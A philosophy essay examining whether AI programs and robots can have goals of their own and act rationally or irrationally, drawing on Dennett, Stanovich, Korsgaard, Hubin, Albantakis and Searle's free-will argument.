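You will be asleep, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other people's robots may compete with it for fuel, and it has to judge when to cooperate with them. It learns from its mistakes and can report on its own internal states. It derives new goals from its task of protecting you, and some of these may occupy it for a century. Another robot might persuade it to give up protecting you.

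Anyone who thinks an artefact can have only its maker's purposes must say that this robot never really plans or decides. Dennett replies that our own goals derive from our genes' "interests" just as the robot's derive from its owner's. He borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as "survival machines", which natural selection designed to preserve their genes.

One difference is that the robot's builder had a purpose in mind, whereas genes and natural selection have no minds. A critic could say that our goals must therefore be our own, because they can't belong to anyone else. But a goal can come from someone who had it first and still become one's own. Suppose a mother wants her daughter to be a doctor and raises her with that in mind. If the daughter comes to want it too, we don't usually say the goal is only her mother's.

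The parity reply works against the argument from origin, but it doesn't answer Searle. He can agree that natural selection built our brains and still say that they are conscious. Dennett's answer to him is more radical: nobody's thoughts have a meaning beyond the best interpretation of what they are for. For example, a frog will snap at a lead pellet as well as at a fly. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about whether its eye signals a fly or just a small dark moving thing, and he thinks the same about people.

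In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) was surprised that philosophers dismissed his argument as too radical, since the biology was not controversial. But one can accept the biology without accepting this view of meaning. Dennett's view also raises a problem for the sufficiency claim, because if no fact determines which of two goals a system has, there may be no fact about whether it acted well by the standard of its goal.

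### Genes and their vehicles

Dennett noted that our interests can diverge from those of our genes. The psychologist Keith Stanovich made this divergence central to his account of rationality in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). Some goals, such as escaping from a predator, serve both the genes and the organism. Others serve the genes at the organism's expense, as when a worker bee stings an intruder and dies defending its relatives. Still others serve the organism but not its genes, as when a couple use contraception to enjoy sex without having children.

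For Stanovich, a person is instrumentally rational if she pursues her own goals effectively, even when this does nothing for her genes. So the origin of a goal doesn't determine whose interests it serves. The desire for sex exists because it spread genes, but a couple who use contraception still get what they want. Stanovich thought people could also examine the goals that evolution gave them and reject some of them, which is the rebellion in the title of his book *The Robot's Rebellion*.

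This supports the parity reply for people more than for chess programs. We can distinguish the bee's interests from its genes' because dying is bad for the bee, but it is much less clear that losing a game is bad for a chess program. If having goals of one's own requires having interests, anyone who claims that programs have their own goals needs to explain what could be good or bad for a program.

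### The robot lawnmower

One could also use the comparison in the parity reply to conclude that pursuing a goal doesn't make either animals or programs agents, rather than that programs have goals of their own because animals do. Desmond argues this way in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*. An agent, in his sense, causes its own behaviour. But he thinks that if natural selection shaped an organism's goal-directed behaviour, the organism causes that behaviour no more than a robot lawnmower causes its own.

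Desmond represents behaviour as a function of what the organism senses:

B = f(Γ).

The function f maps Γ (gamma), all the sensory inputs, to B, the resulting behaviour. A simple f might make a bird fly south when the days get shorter. Desmond asks what explains f. If natural selection does, then it has determined in advance what the bird will do, as an engineer determines when a lawnmower will turn. He admits that biologists can't yet explain whole organisms this way, but he thinks the possibility is enough to show that pursuing a goal doesn't require agency.

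Desmond attributes agency to an organism when natural selection has left its choice open. An organism may inherit several goals that don't settle what to do in a new or uncertain situation, so it has to weigh them and decide for itself. Desmond calls this deliberation. He doesn't think it requires a mind like ours, and applies the idea to bacteria swimming towards food as well as to animals choosing mates.

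The comparison with the lawnmower assumes that an earlier cause makes a later one irrelevant. But when a boy kicks his legs in a certain way because a swimming teacher taught him to, he still does the kicking. Desmond also appeals to a mathematical result that some decision problems with incomplete information are undecidable. That result concerns whether any method can always find the best plan. An organism could still do fairly well in such an environment by following a simple program.

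Desmond's alternative comes close to the sufficiency claim, since it makes choosing among goals, and not merely having one, the mark of an agent. It may also count some programs as agents. AlphaZero regularly meets positions that its programmers never considered, though it has only one final goal to weigh there. Chance is a harder problem for Desmond, because after contracting, *Stentor* settles its next response as if by a coin toss. That decides something natural selection left open, but it hardly makes the choice more the cell's own.

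### A history of learning

Even if an outside origin doesn't disqualify a goal, the system might need to have learned the goal for it to count as the system's own. Dennett quotes a letter in which Dretske said that people could make an artefact that acquired purposes of its own, but not one that had them from the moment it was made. On this view, the robot guarding the capsule would start with its builder's purposes and might acquire its own during its first days or years of service.

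This proposal counts against premise 1, because it allows programs to have their own goals. Butlin thinks programs trained by reinforcement learning can meet even his stricter version of the requirement. The CoinRun program would then own its goal of going right, but Stockfish 8 wouldn't own its preference for a queen over a rook, because a programmer wrote that in.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske needs a line between the period when an internal state acquires its function and the period when it can be wrong, but nothing seems to mark that line.

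The human duplicate that forms by chance in a swamp is a more direct test case. It feels thirsty, sees a tap and walks towards it. By the history test, getting a drink is not yet its goal. But it can't be a designer's goal, because there was no designer, or the goal of the person the duplicate resembles, who may not be thirsty. Someone who accepts the history test has to say that, for now, nobody has this goal, even though the duplicate would presumably say that it does.

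### Self-maintenance

Another proposal would let the duplicate own its goals immediately. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that values come from living things' need to keep themselves going. An organism dies if it stops rebuilding its own parts, so some conditions are good for it and others bad. Organisms have evolved ways to detect the difference before it is too late, such as a bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry.

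Heylighen doesn't think every organism chooses its goals. A bacterium moves towards food, but only more cognitively advanced organisms can imagine several futures and consciously pick one to aim for. He calls this ability "autotely" and attributes it to humans and probably other mammals. (The term resembles "autotelic", but the robot arm that sets its own practice tasks would not qualify.)

Heylighen thinks AI systems have only goals that serve someone else's. Suppose a person asks a language model to plan a wedding. The model may set itself the task of finding a hall, but only because the person wants the wedding. If the power failed, he says, the model would stop and do nothing to restore it. On this view, the model's goals are real but subordinate to its user's, which supports something like premise 1 for a reason unrelated to observers.

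Dennett's robot is a harder case for Heylighen, because it finds its own energy and avoids damage. It does so for the sleeper's sake, but it could go on doing so after the sleeper had died. If it could also make its own spare parts, it would do much of what Heylighen thinks distinguishes a living thing. Replying that natural selection didn't shape the robot wouldn't help him much, because natural selection didn't shape the duplicate either, and the duplicate has as much to lose as anyone else.

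People also have goals that work against their own survival. A hunger striker's goal is as much her own as her wish for food, and perhaps more so. Heylighen could reply that her ability to choose goals evolved from a need to survive, even though this choice threatens her life. That may well be true, but then self-maintenance is at most a test of whether a system can have goals of its own, not of whether a particular goal is its own.

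### Two animats

Larissa Albantakis looked for an answer in a system's causal structure. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes simulated creatures, called animats, that evolved in a world 16 squares by 36. Blocks fell one at a time, drifting left or right, and an animat had to move sideways to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its brain had up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them, each either on or off. The animats that caught and avoided the most blocks had the most offspring.

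The researchers ran 50 separate populations for 60,000 generations, and 13 evolved animats that performed the task perfectly. In seven of these, signals passed only forwards through the brain, from sensors to motors, while in the other six some connections formed loops. An observer would say that both kinds of animat were trying to catch the small blocks. Albantakis asked whether that goal meant anything for the animats themselves.

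She used Φ (phi), a measure from integrated information theory. It roughly measures how much a system's parts constrain one another's past and future states in ways that would be lost if the system were divided. Suppose two elements, A and B, each copy the other's last state. Cutting the connection in either direction removes some of these constraints, so Φ is above zero. Now suppose that A copies a sensor and B copies A. B has no effect on A, so cutting every connection from B to A removes no constraints, and Φ is zero.

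The forward-only brain had a Φ of zero. Albantakis compared it with a looped brain, where Φ was above zero only for the two hidden elements, because the sensors received nothing from the rest of the brain and the motors sent nothing back. She concluded that these two elements formed an entity with its own causal boundary, while the forward-only brain was just a series of switches. The two animats were equally good at the task. In a harder task that needed more memory, animats evolved more integrated brains, perhaps because loops let a brain do more with fewer elements.

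Albantakis thought the animats, including the looped one, were still a long way from having goals, and that nobody yet knew what structure a system needs to experience them. At most, the study suggests that goals require a single entity to belong to. But by her own account, information must have a physical basis to have any effect, and the computer running the simulation was wired differently from either brain. Φ therefore describes a device built to match the diagram, and may not describe anything that existed during the simulation.

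Searle and two defenders of the theory, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, had already argued in 2013 about whether such a device would have its structure independently of observers. Koch and Tononi wrote to The New York Review of Books that integrated information consists of differences that make a difference to the system itself. Searle replied that it was still relative to an observer, and that even if it weren't, this wouldn't explain why the system should be conscious. His second point is stronger than his first, because whether A affects B doesn't depend on who is looking, though someone may have to choose which parts to count as elements.

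Albantakis says that a forward-only network could in principle perform any task, given enough elements and time. So a machine with loops and one without could form the same goals, score them the same way and select the same one. If only the looped machine can have goals of its own, as the integration test implies, and rationality requires such goals, then forming and selecting goals isn't enough for rationality. But the study doesn't address whether rationality requires them, and the argument depends on showing that it does.

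### Conscious goals from outside

Suppose engineers built a conscious robot and gave it a single desire, to deliver the post. It feels eager in the morning and disappointed when a letter is lost. This robot would meet Searle's requirement for real motivation, even though its desire came entirely from its makers. Similarly, if a hypnotist suggests to a man that he will want to open a window, the man may later feel that desire vividly, but we might still hesitate to call it his own.

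So Searle's requirement is different from the requirement of ownership. If the problem is that a program isn't conscious, it doesn't matter who supplied its goals. The replies don't answer this part of the objection, but it needs an argument that rationality, and not just motivation in Searle's sense, requires consciousness. If the problem is instead that the goals came from outside, the parity reply is a good answer, and none of the three tests gives a clear reason to exclude every program.

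Whether a system's goals are its own may still matter when we say that it has made a mistake. The drinks machine in Panama makes mistakes only by its owner's standard. The CoinRun program fails by its makers' standard when it runs past the coin, but it does what its own goal requires.

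## Whether a system can fail by the standard of its own goals

It is unclear whether the CoinRun program could ever fail by its own standard. Suppose it ran to the middle of a level, turned round and ran back to the start. We could say that it had failed to go right, or that its goal was to reach the middle and come back. If a system's goal is whatever it ends up pursuing, it can never act irrationally, and calling it rational says only that it acted. Even the weaker reading of the sufficiency claim would then fail, because a system that can't go wrong isn't open to assessment.

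Economists face the same problem when they define preferences by choices. Under the doctrine of revealed preference, to prefer tea to coffee is just to choose tea, or be disposed to choose it, when both are available. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, cites the economist Amartya Sen's complaint that, by this definition, people can hardly avoid maximising their own utility unless they are inconsistent. Hubin compares such a theory to the king in *The Little Prince*, who can't bear disobedience and so commands only what will happen anyway, such as a sunset at the time given in his almanac.

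### Korsgaard's argument

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks this problem affects a much more popular view. Many followers of David Hume hold that practical reason requires people only to take the means to their ends, and that the ends depend on their desires. Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, a paper that first appeared in 1997, argues that this requirement can't stand alone. As Hubin presents the argument, it runs roughly as follows:

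1. A principle can guide an agent only if the agent could violate it.
2. The means-end principle requires an agent to take the means to her ends.
3. If her ends are whatever she actually pursues, then anything she does complies with the principle, so it can't guide her.
4. So if the principle is to guide her, her ends must differ from what she actually pursues.
5. Her ends could then be what she has reason to want, or they could be what she "really wants" as opposed to what she wants at the moment.
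6. If they are what she has reason to want, there must be reasons for ends.
7. If they are what she really wants, it must be true that she ought to pursue what she really wants, even when she is tempted not to.
8. Neither of these further claims follows from the means-end principle, so that principle can't stand alone.

For example, a student who wants a degree goes to a party the night before her exam. If her end is whatever she is pursuing, then her end is the party, and catching the bus there was a good means to it. To say that she failed by her own standard, we have to give the degree some authority over the party, and the means-end principle doesn't do that.

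Hubin doubts the first premise because a person can follow a rule that he couldn't have broken. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, volunteers believed they were giving another person electric shocks, but the shocks were fake. A volunteer who refused to press the button because he wouldn't harm an innocent person was following such a rule, since the button harmed nobody. Hubin thinks the king's commands are empty because the king fits them to what he expects people to do, not because they can't be broken. This corrects the first premise, but the idea that ends are whatever an agent pursues still fails, because it also fits the standard to the conduct.

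### Goals across many situations

The best Humean reply is that it's easy to distinguish a person's ends from what she is doing. Hubin imagines a woman called Amelia who keeps provoking her overbearing mother, although she doesn't want a quarrel. Suppose she then tries to keep the peace, because she thinks this will lead to a healthier relationship, when in fact only standing up to her mother would. By the standard of her own end, she is now pursuing the wrong thing. (If she has no way of knowing this, she is mistaken but not irrational.)

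We can infer Amelia's end from what she does in many other situations, rather than from what she is doing now. Perhaps she has turned down a job abroad to stay near her mother, and is delighted whenever her mother asks for her opinion. Few goals would explain everything she does, even though a single act is compatible with almost any goal. The CoinRun researchers used a similar method when they moved the coin and opened the end wall. They had learned from many levels that the program goes right, so they could count it as a failure if the program ran back to the start.

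Hubin points out that behaviour alone never shows which features of a situation mattered to the agent, so this method requires assumptions about what the agent believes and values. Researchers can sometimes check those assumptions for a program by looking inside it, as they did with the Sokoban program's plans.

A Humean can also explain why people call some conduct irrational. Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason?*, suggests that "irrational" may describe conduct that comes from a fleeting desire and conflicts with a more stable one. His example is a footballer who flies into a rage and commits a foul that costs his team the match. The footballer wanted to win before the foul and presumably wants to afterwards, so we can criticise him by a standard he accepts most of the time.

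Korsgaard would ask why the footballer ought to follow his stable desire. Hubin answers that for a Humean, an action is rationally advisable if and only if it serves the agent's ultimate ends, and those ends are neither advisable nor inadvisable in themselves. He compares them to the metre bar in Paris, an example he borrows from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The bar was the standard for judging other measurements, so it made no sense to ask whether the bar itself was correct.

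This answer makes rational advice much less authoritative. Hubin says he would urge a convinced Nazi to act against the Nazi's own reasons in this sense. But the weaker reading of the sufficiency claim needs only a standard by which a system can fail, and the Humean has supplied one, provided the system has lasting goals.

### An agent that gives up

Suppose a man starts learning the piano and quits after three weeks, when the scales become dull. He then studies Spanish until he reaches the irregular verbs, and takes up running until the first cold morning. After thirty weeks he has tried ten things for three weeks each and finished none, though he could have finished three if each took ten weeks. Is he irrational, or has he only changed his goals?

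The man never keeps a goal while refusing to take the means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to escape that kind of incoherence: intending the means, dropping the goal, or giving up the belief that the goal requires those means. He always drops the goal, which is sometimes sensible. In one of Finlay's examples, a husband wants to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary but finds that he could get one only by stealing it, so he should give up on the ring.

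Finlay thinks that people who knowingly fail to take a necessary means have always dropped the end. He argues that intending an end includes intending to do whatever is necessary for it. If you intend to find a kitten on a dark floor and believe that you can do so only by turning on the light, then you intend to turn on the light. A smoker who resolves never to smoke again and then knowingly lights a cigarette has given up that resolution. He may hide this from himself by thinking that his deadline for quitting hasn't yet passed in another time zone. Finlay concludes that nobody can violate the means-end principle, so it isn't a norm.

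Forgetting is a problem for this argument. Someone who means to post a letter can walk past the postbox, and we would normally say she still intends to post it. Finlay suggests that this is a failure of memory, or that she doesn't have the intention at that moment. But if the intention directs her behaviour again when she gets home and sees the letter, it is simpler to say she had it all along and failed to act on it. A program could fail in the same way if it stored a goal but didn't consult it when choosing a move.

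Finlay also quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz's suggestion that a person's feelings show whether she still has an end. If she fails to pursue it and feels conflict or remorse, she may not have abandoned it. Finlay objects that people can also feel remorse over ends they never adopted but thought they should have. So if the man regrets giving up the piano, his regret is some evidence, but not proof, that he still wants to play it.

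Korsgaard was more severe about someone like him in an earlier book, *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She wrote that if she always let herself be "derailed by difficulty or dread or dullness", she would never really will an end, and different desires would move her in turn. Finlay replies that this gives her no reason to avoid giving in occasionally, just as the value of brushing one's teeth doesn't make it a disaster to skip one evening.

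Korsgaard's point applies to the sufficiency claim even if she is wrong about what people ought to do. A system with a goal, in the sense defined earlier, adjusts its behaviour when conditions change. An agent that abandoned every goal at the first obstacle would hardly adjust at all. It might be better to say that it had impulses rather than goals, in which case it wouldn't meet the first condition.

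The man who gives up is a less extreme case because he does practise for three weeks. Criticising him requires a standard that covers a longer period. Michael Bratman provided one in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), arguing that intentions should be stable, meaning that an agent shouldn't reconsider them without good cause. A piano student who breaks her wrist has good cause. People have limited time to deliberate and need to coordinate with others and with their own later plans, so someone who reopened every decision would get little done.

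*The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (Raz, 2005) quotes a passage in which Bratman says that when we assess an agent's rationality, we are concerned with the processes and habits that lead to an intention. The man's fault could then be his habit of reconsidering whenever something gets hard, even if each decision to stop looked reasonable at the time.

But whether the habit is a fault depends on what else he wants. If he has wanted all along to be good at something, the habit defeats a goal he still has. If he cares about the piano for three weeks and afterwards doesn't wish he had continued, he has changed his goals, which isn't irrational, and stability would only have made him serve a goal he no longer has. The animal that kept turning back to the pond was different, because it was hungry the whole time.

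### Can a decision create a reason?

We might criticise the man more quickly by saying that deciding to learn the piano gave him a reason to practise. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, because the agent would create a reason just by deciding. Raz objects that deciding to murder an innocent person doesn't give someone a reason to buy poison. One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the philosopher Mark Schroeder, is that the murderer does have a reason, but other reasons outweigh it so heavily that mentioning it sounds odd.

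Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, tries to avoid bootstrapping. He takes the means-end principle to forbid a combination of attitudes. If you intend to kill someone and believe that you can do so only with poison, you must either intend to get the poison or give up the intention to kill. The requirement doesn't favour getting the poison. Raz doesn't think this solves the problem. He argues that if you have a reason to do one of two things, you have some reason to do each, because doing either complies with it. On this view, the murderer would again have a reason to get the poison.

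In Raz's own view, reasons for taking the means to an end come from the value of that end, whether or not anyone has adopted it. In his example, a mother who cares only about her career still has a reason to buy food for her two-year-old, even though feeding the child isn't one of her ends.

To explain what is wrong with someone who ignores the means to her own end, Raz imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a car and knows that she must make an offer for it, but does not intend to make one. Something has gone wrong, whether or not the car is worth buying. Raz thinks her capacity to respond to reasons, as she perceives them, has malfunctioned. The standards for how well people deliberate also cover whether they can stop dithering, stick to a conclusion and reconsider it when appropriate. So he doubts that instrumental rationality is a distinct kind of rationality.

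If Raz is right, it's hard to see how a chess program could be irrational. He thinks having an end involves believing it worth having, at least other things being equal, and a chess program presumably has no opinion about whether winning is worthwhile. But he also says irrationality can consist in faulty functioning and needn't involve failing to conform to a reason. Someone could apply that part of his view to programs, but would then have to say which function counts.

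### Three dollars poorer

Some failures show up only across several choices. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. It starts with C and $10, and a trader offers it three swaps.

| Swap | What the agent now has | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | C | $10 |
| C for B | B | $9 |
| B for A | A | $8 |
| A for C | C | $7 |

The agent has C again, as it did at the start, but is $3 poorer. If it prefers C and $10 to C and $7, it has done worse by its own standard than if it had refused every offer. Yet each time it selected something it preferred and acted on that selection. The example therefore counts against the stronger reading of the sufficiency claim without assuming that A, B or C is worth wanting.

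The money-pump argument assumes that the agent cares only about what it has at the end. Hubin describes a spa that charges a dollar to enter each room. Arnold pays to sit in the Jacuzzi, then pays to use the sauna, then the swimming pool, and then the Jacuzzi again. He has spent three more dollars to end up back where he was, but nobody would think him foolish, because he wanted to spend some time in each room. His behaviour looks just like the agent's, so behaviour alone can't show that the agent was irrational. Similarly, the slime mould's inconsistent choices don't show that it lost anything it wanted.

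The example also assumes that the agent doesn't look ahead. Suppose it knows that the trader will make all three offers, and that a refusal ends the trading. If it held A, it would accept the last swap, so accepting the second would leave it with C and $7. It prefers to keep B and $9, so it would refuse the second swap. It therefore accepts only the first swap, because it is willing to pay $1 to have B instead of C. Its preferences are still circular, but they no longer lead it to pay $3 to end up with C again.

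So a preference cycle exposes an agent to a loss but doesn't guarantee one. For the loss to occur, the trader must exist and the agent's preferences must stay the same throughout. If the agent had stopped liking B after a minute, each swap might have been a reasonable response to a change of taste.

### A robot that rights cylinders

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit describe a much simpler system, a small robot on a table with some cylinders. When a cylinder falls over, the robot moves to it and sets it upright. List and Pettit count the robot as an agent because it has states that represent how things are around it, has states that specify how things should be, and can process both so that it acts when they don't match.

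The robot doesn't meet the sufficiency claim's conditions, because it has one goal and never acquires or selects another. But List and Pettit's conditions include something that the sufficiency claim leaves out, which is a representation of the facts, separate from the goal. This makes it possible to distinguish several ways in which the robot could go wrong. Suppose a cylinder has fallen on its left and the robot moves to the right:

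- If a wheel slipped, the robot failed physically. Finlay makes a similar point about a person who trips because someone has tied his shoelaces together, who may be clumsy but isn't irrational.
- If the robot's sensor registered the cylinder as upright, it was wrong about the facts.
- If it registered that the cylinder had fallen, and its wheels worked, but its processing sent it the wrong way, it failed to act on its own goal and its own information.

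The last failure is the closest to irrationality. The robot contains both the information that the cylinder is down and the specification that it should be up, and its movement conflicts with the two together. A critic could still call this a malfunction and say that the robot is no more irrational than a broken clock, but the clock contains nothing that represents the right time apart from the position of its hands.

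### What Bennett's bees would need

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought that a system needs much more than this. In *Rationality* (1964), he defined rationality as whatever sharply separates human intellectual capacity from that of other known species, then asked what one would have to add to honeybees to make them rational. A scout bee's dance lets other bees find the food it has found. In *Jonathan Bennett's Rationality*, Dennett explains how Bennett built on this example.

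Real bees dance in a regular way, so we can describe their dances with rules. But Bennett thought that bees *have* a rule only if they can break it and other bees recognise the breach. He imagined a performance he called denial, which a bee gives only when it knows that another bee has just broken the rules.

The bees must also be able to challenge denials. Otherwise, one irresponsible bee could deny everything and leave the whole community without reasons for any claim. Bennett also gave his bees ways to refer to the past and make general statements, so they could respond appropriately to more than the particular thing in front of them, such as what happened yesterday or what is always true.

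Dennett thinks this leaves out the cases in between, where an organism does something for a reason without having the reason itself. Some gazelles leap high while a predator chases them. This shows the predator that they are too fit to be worth chasing, but neither animal has to understand that. Young children also say thousands of things before they show clear signs of having reasons for saying them. If Dennett is right, there may be no exact point at which a bee's mistakes become irrational.

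Bennett's requirement that someone recognise the breach seems too strong for the weaker reading of the sufficiency claim. The people in Simon's example who looked for patterns in a random sequence did worse than they could have, and almost none noticed. Their guesses would have been just as bad if no experimenter had noticed either. But a system's ability to recognise errors provides evidence of what its goal is. If the robot knocked over a cylinder and then went back to set it upright, this would suggest that knocking it over had not been the goal.

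### Which standard to add

A system could meet the three conditions yet replace its goal whenever it acts against it, and such a system could never fail. For us to assess a system by its own goals, it needs a goal that lasts beyond a single choice and can be identified independently of that choice. It also needs information about what would serve the goal, and it must be possible for its behaviour to conflict with both. The system fails by its own standard when it still has the goal and the information but does something else that it could have avoided.

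Biological function can't supply this standard by itself. DiDomenico reports an objection from the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, who imagines that natural selection had favoured people who sometimes have sex with fertile partners regardless of the consequences. That wouldn't make doing so reasonable. DiDomenico replies that the function belongs to our general capacity to represent and weigh reasons, so selection doesn't have to determine which reasons we act on. This might explain why a mind that can't weigh reasons is defective, as a heart that can't pump is. But a capacity can work normally and still sometimes produce a choice that defeats the agent's goal.

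A mechanism can supply the standard if it stores or computes something that its behaviour can depart from. Leela's network sometimes departed from its own ratings, playing a quiet move even though it rated the position after a sacrifice more highly. Korsgaard could ask why the rating, and not the move, should count as what the network really aims at. A Humean can answer by pointing to its other games, in which it finds many winning sacrifices. A goal of winning explains both those sacrifices and most of its quiet moves, while a goal of playing quietly wouldn't explain the sacrifices. If the goal is winning, the quiet move was a mistake, and would have been even if the opponent had blundered on the next turn and lost.

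## The argument that rationality requires free will

Given the same position, Leela's network computes the same numbers and plays the same move every time. So when it played a quiet move instead of a winning sacrifice, in one sense it could not have done anything else. Searle would conclude from this alone that the move was neither rational nor irrational. He agrees that rationality requires being able to go wrong, but he thinks only an agent with free will can.

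Searle argued in *Rationality in Action* (2001) that beliefs and desires tend to cause an action directly only when the action is irrational, as when an addict takes a drug. In most rational action, he thought, there is a gap between the desire and the decision. In steps, his argument is:

1. An agent can act rationally only if she could also act irrationally.
2. She could act irrationally only if she has a choice that her beliefs and desires do not already fix.
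3. To have such a choice is to have free will.
4. So an agent can act rationally only if she has free will.

If rationality requires free will, forming and selecting goals isn't enough to make an agent rational, because a program can do both, and act on the goals it selects, while its earlier states determine every step. Adding randomness wouldn't give the program free will, since Searle doesn't count random actions as free.

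### Three gaps

Suppose a man is wondering whether to swim the English Channel. He would raise money for a hospital, but the water is cold and he might fail. These considerations don't seem to force him either way, so there is a gap between his reasons and his decision. He decides to swim. On the morning of the swim, his decision doesn't make him walk into the water, so there is a second gap, between the decision and the start of the action. Six hours later he feels sick, and having started doesn't make him continue. The third gap is between starting an action and finishing it.

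In his 2010 lecture *Consciousness and The Problem of Free Will*, Searle describes these as parts of one continuous gap. He thinks we experience nothing like it in perception. If a Channel swimmer looks at a nearby boat in daylight, it isn't up to him whether he sees it.

According to Douglass's review of *Rationality in Action*, Searle calls weakness of will "as common as wine in France" and takes it as confirmation that the gap is real. But if the swimmer climbs into the boat while still thinking that he ought to go on, this shows only that his decision wasn't enough by itself to make him finish. His decision, the cold, his tiredness and the sight of the boat may together have been enough to make him stop.

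Searle defines a free action as one that the agent's whole prior state, including the state of the brain, does not determine. Weakness of will is not enough to show that actions are free in this sense, because it is evidence only of a gap between a decision and an action, not between an action and everything that came before it.

### Is the gap real?

Searle accepts that the experience of a gap could be an illusion. In his lecture he even says that, from what we now know, determinism seems "overwhelmingly likely" to be true. He treats whether the gap exists as an open question about the brain.

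Many people think neuroscience has already settled whether we have free will. In experiments by Deecke, Grözinger and Kornhuber, which Benjamin Libet later extended, people pushed a button whenever they liked and noted on a clock when they had decided to. Activity in a part of the brain involved in movement rose 200 to 300 milliseconds before they were aware of the decision, but this doesn't show that the activity was a sufficient cause of the movement. Searle replies that they had already agreed to push the button at some point, so their brains were getting ready, and Libet himself thought they could still veto the movement.

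Searle holds that free will requires a gap in the workings of the brain itself. Freeman explains in *Can rationality be kicked into a gap?* that this gap would lie between the brain's total state at one time and its state at a later time. According to Mele's review of *Freedom and Neurobiology*, Searle proposes that consciousness shares the indeterminism of quantum physics without being random. Mele cites David Hodgson's view that quantum effects quickly cancel out in anything as hot, wet and massive as neurons. Others, including Libet, deny that anyone knows this.

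Douglass doubts that we experience a gap. Nobody experiences causal sufficiency, he says, so it's hard to see how anyone could experience its absence. He suggests that what we feel is having to decide now, or perhaps nervousness about deciding. In a comment on Gualtiero's *Free Will from Neurobiology?*, the philosopher Eddy Nahmias also called Searle's description of the experience suspect. When you suddenly remember a forgotten name, for example, you don't notice what caused you to remember it, but that isn't the same as noticing that nothing caused it.

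If the gap is an illusion, step 4 implies that nobody has ever acted rationally, not even someone who looked both ways before crossing a road. Douglass thinks this can't be right. Searle could instead draw the weaker conclusion that rational agents must take themselves to be free, whether or not they are. His claim that rational activity "presupposes" free will allows this reading. But people can presuppose something false, so the weaker conclusion doesn't make free will a condition of rationality.

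### Do reasons have to fall short?

Step 2 assumes that if an agent's beliefs and desires determine what she does, she lacks the ability to go wrong that rationality requires. The addict makes it plausible that such an agent isn't rational. But his action may instead be irrational because he would take the drug whatever the reasons against it. By contrast, a woman who takes an umbrella because she believes it is about to rain would leave the umbrella at home if she heard that the rain had passed. Her belief and her wish to stay dry may be enough to make her take it, but she is still responding to her reasons.

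Tuomela (2002), in a review of *Rationality in Action*, criticises Searle's definition of a reason, which requires an agent to regard her reasons as not causally sufficient for her action. Tuomela objects that someone may well regard the coming rain as a sufficient reason and cause for carrying an umbrella. He adds that children act for reasons although they aren't sophisticated enough to understand such a definition. A three-year-old who fetches a stool to reach the biscuits has a reason to do so but no opinion about causal sufficiency. Searle could reply that the child only has to experience the gap, not describe it, but that reply would rely on the experience that Douglass and Nahmias question.

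Tuomela's main objection concerns what happens after a decision. Suppose someone decides to air a room and opens the window, and nothing goes wrong. Tuomela thinks that this person's desires, beliefs and intention were together a sufficient cause of opening the window in this case. The person was still in control, because he was monitoring what he did and could have corrected it. This is a good objection to the second and third gaps, but it doesn't apply to the first, since Tuomela grants that desires and beliefs don't cause the intention.

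The philosopher Leo Zaibert raised another difficulty in *Rationality in action*, a 2001 symposium by Searle, Smith and colleagues. He took Searle to hold that an action is irrational whenever there is no gap, and found this obscure in connection with what Searle calls recognitional rationality, where an agent only has to recognise a reason. For example, a driver who sees a child run into the road brakes without deliberating, and braking never seems optional to her. If every action without a gap is irrational, so is hers, yet it is clearly reasonable. Tuomela also quotes Searle as saying that recognising a valid reason is "enough to guarantee" that a person acts on it, which seems to leave no gap.

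Some important decisions also seem to leave no gap. Martin Luther refused to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church and supposedly said that he could do no other. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, reports that Dennett took this as a free choice without alternatives. List disagrees because he thinks Luther could have recanted if he had been prepared to abandon his values. On List's reading, Luther had an alternative but still no gap. If his values were enough to make him refuse, his refusal doesn't seem less rational for that reason.

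Searle fills the gap by saying that the agent makes a reason effective by choosing to act on it. But if she could have chosen to act on a different reason, with exactly the same reasons, character and brain state, then nothing about her beforehand explains why she chose the one she did. Her choice then looks more like the coin toss that Searle wanted to avoid.

### Acting under the idea of freedom

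In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant made a claim close to the weaker version of Searle's conclusion. He thought that a rational being can act only under the idea of freedom. When we judge something, we have to regard our own reason as the source of the judgement. If we thought an outside impulse had produced it, we would no longer regard it as a judgement of our reason. Kant held that a being who must act under the idea of freedom is free for practical purposes, so the laws that would bind a free being also bind this one. He didn't offer this as a theoretical proof that the will is free.

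Searle gives the example of a waiter offering you pork or veal. You can't reply that you are a determinist and will just wait and see what happens, because even refusing to choose would be something you chose to do. Searle contrasts this with colour. People who came to believe that colours were an illusion could live accordingly, but a determinist can't stop making decisions.

It is less clear that the diner has to assume her decision lacks sufficient causes. She has to assume she doesn't yet know what she will order, and that what she orders depends on what she decides. Both can be true even if determinism is true. A determinist who just waits to see what she will order has misunderstood determinism, because her decision is one of the causes of her dinner. Similarly, the total of a long bill is fixed before anyone adds it up, but someone who wants to know the total still has to do the sum.

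A more ambitious argument claims that anyone who denies free will undermines her own reasoning:

1. If determinism is true, earlier causes fix every belief, including the belief in determinism.
2. If earlier causes fix a belief, nobody holds it for good reasons.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody believes in it for good reasons.

Even if this argument worked, it wouldn't show that determinism is false, since people can hold a true belief for bad reasons. Step 2 is also doubtful. If a doctor's understanding of an X-ray makes her believe a bone is broken, the X-ray is both a cause of her belief and a good reason for it.

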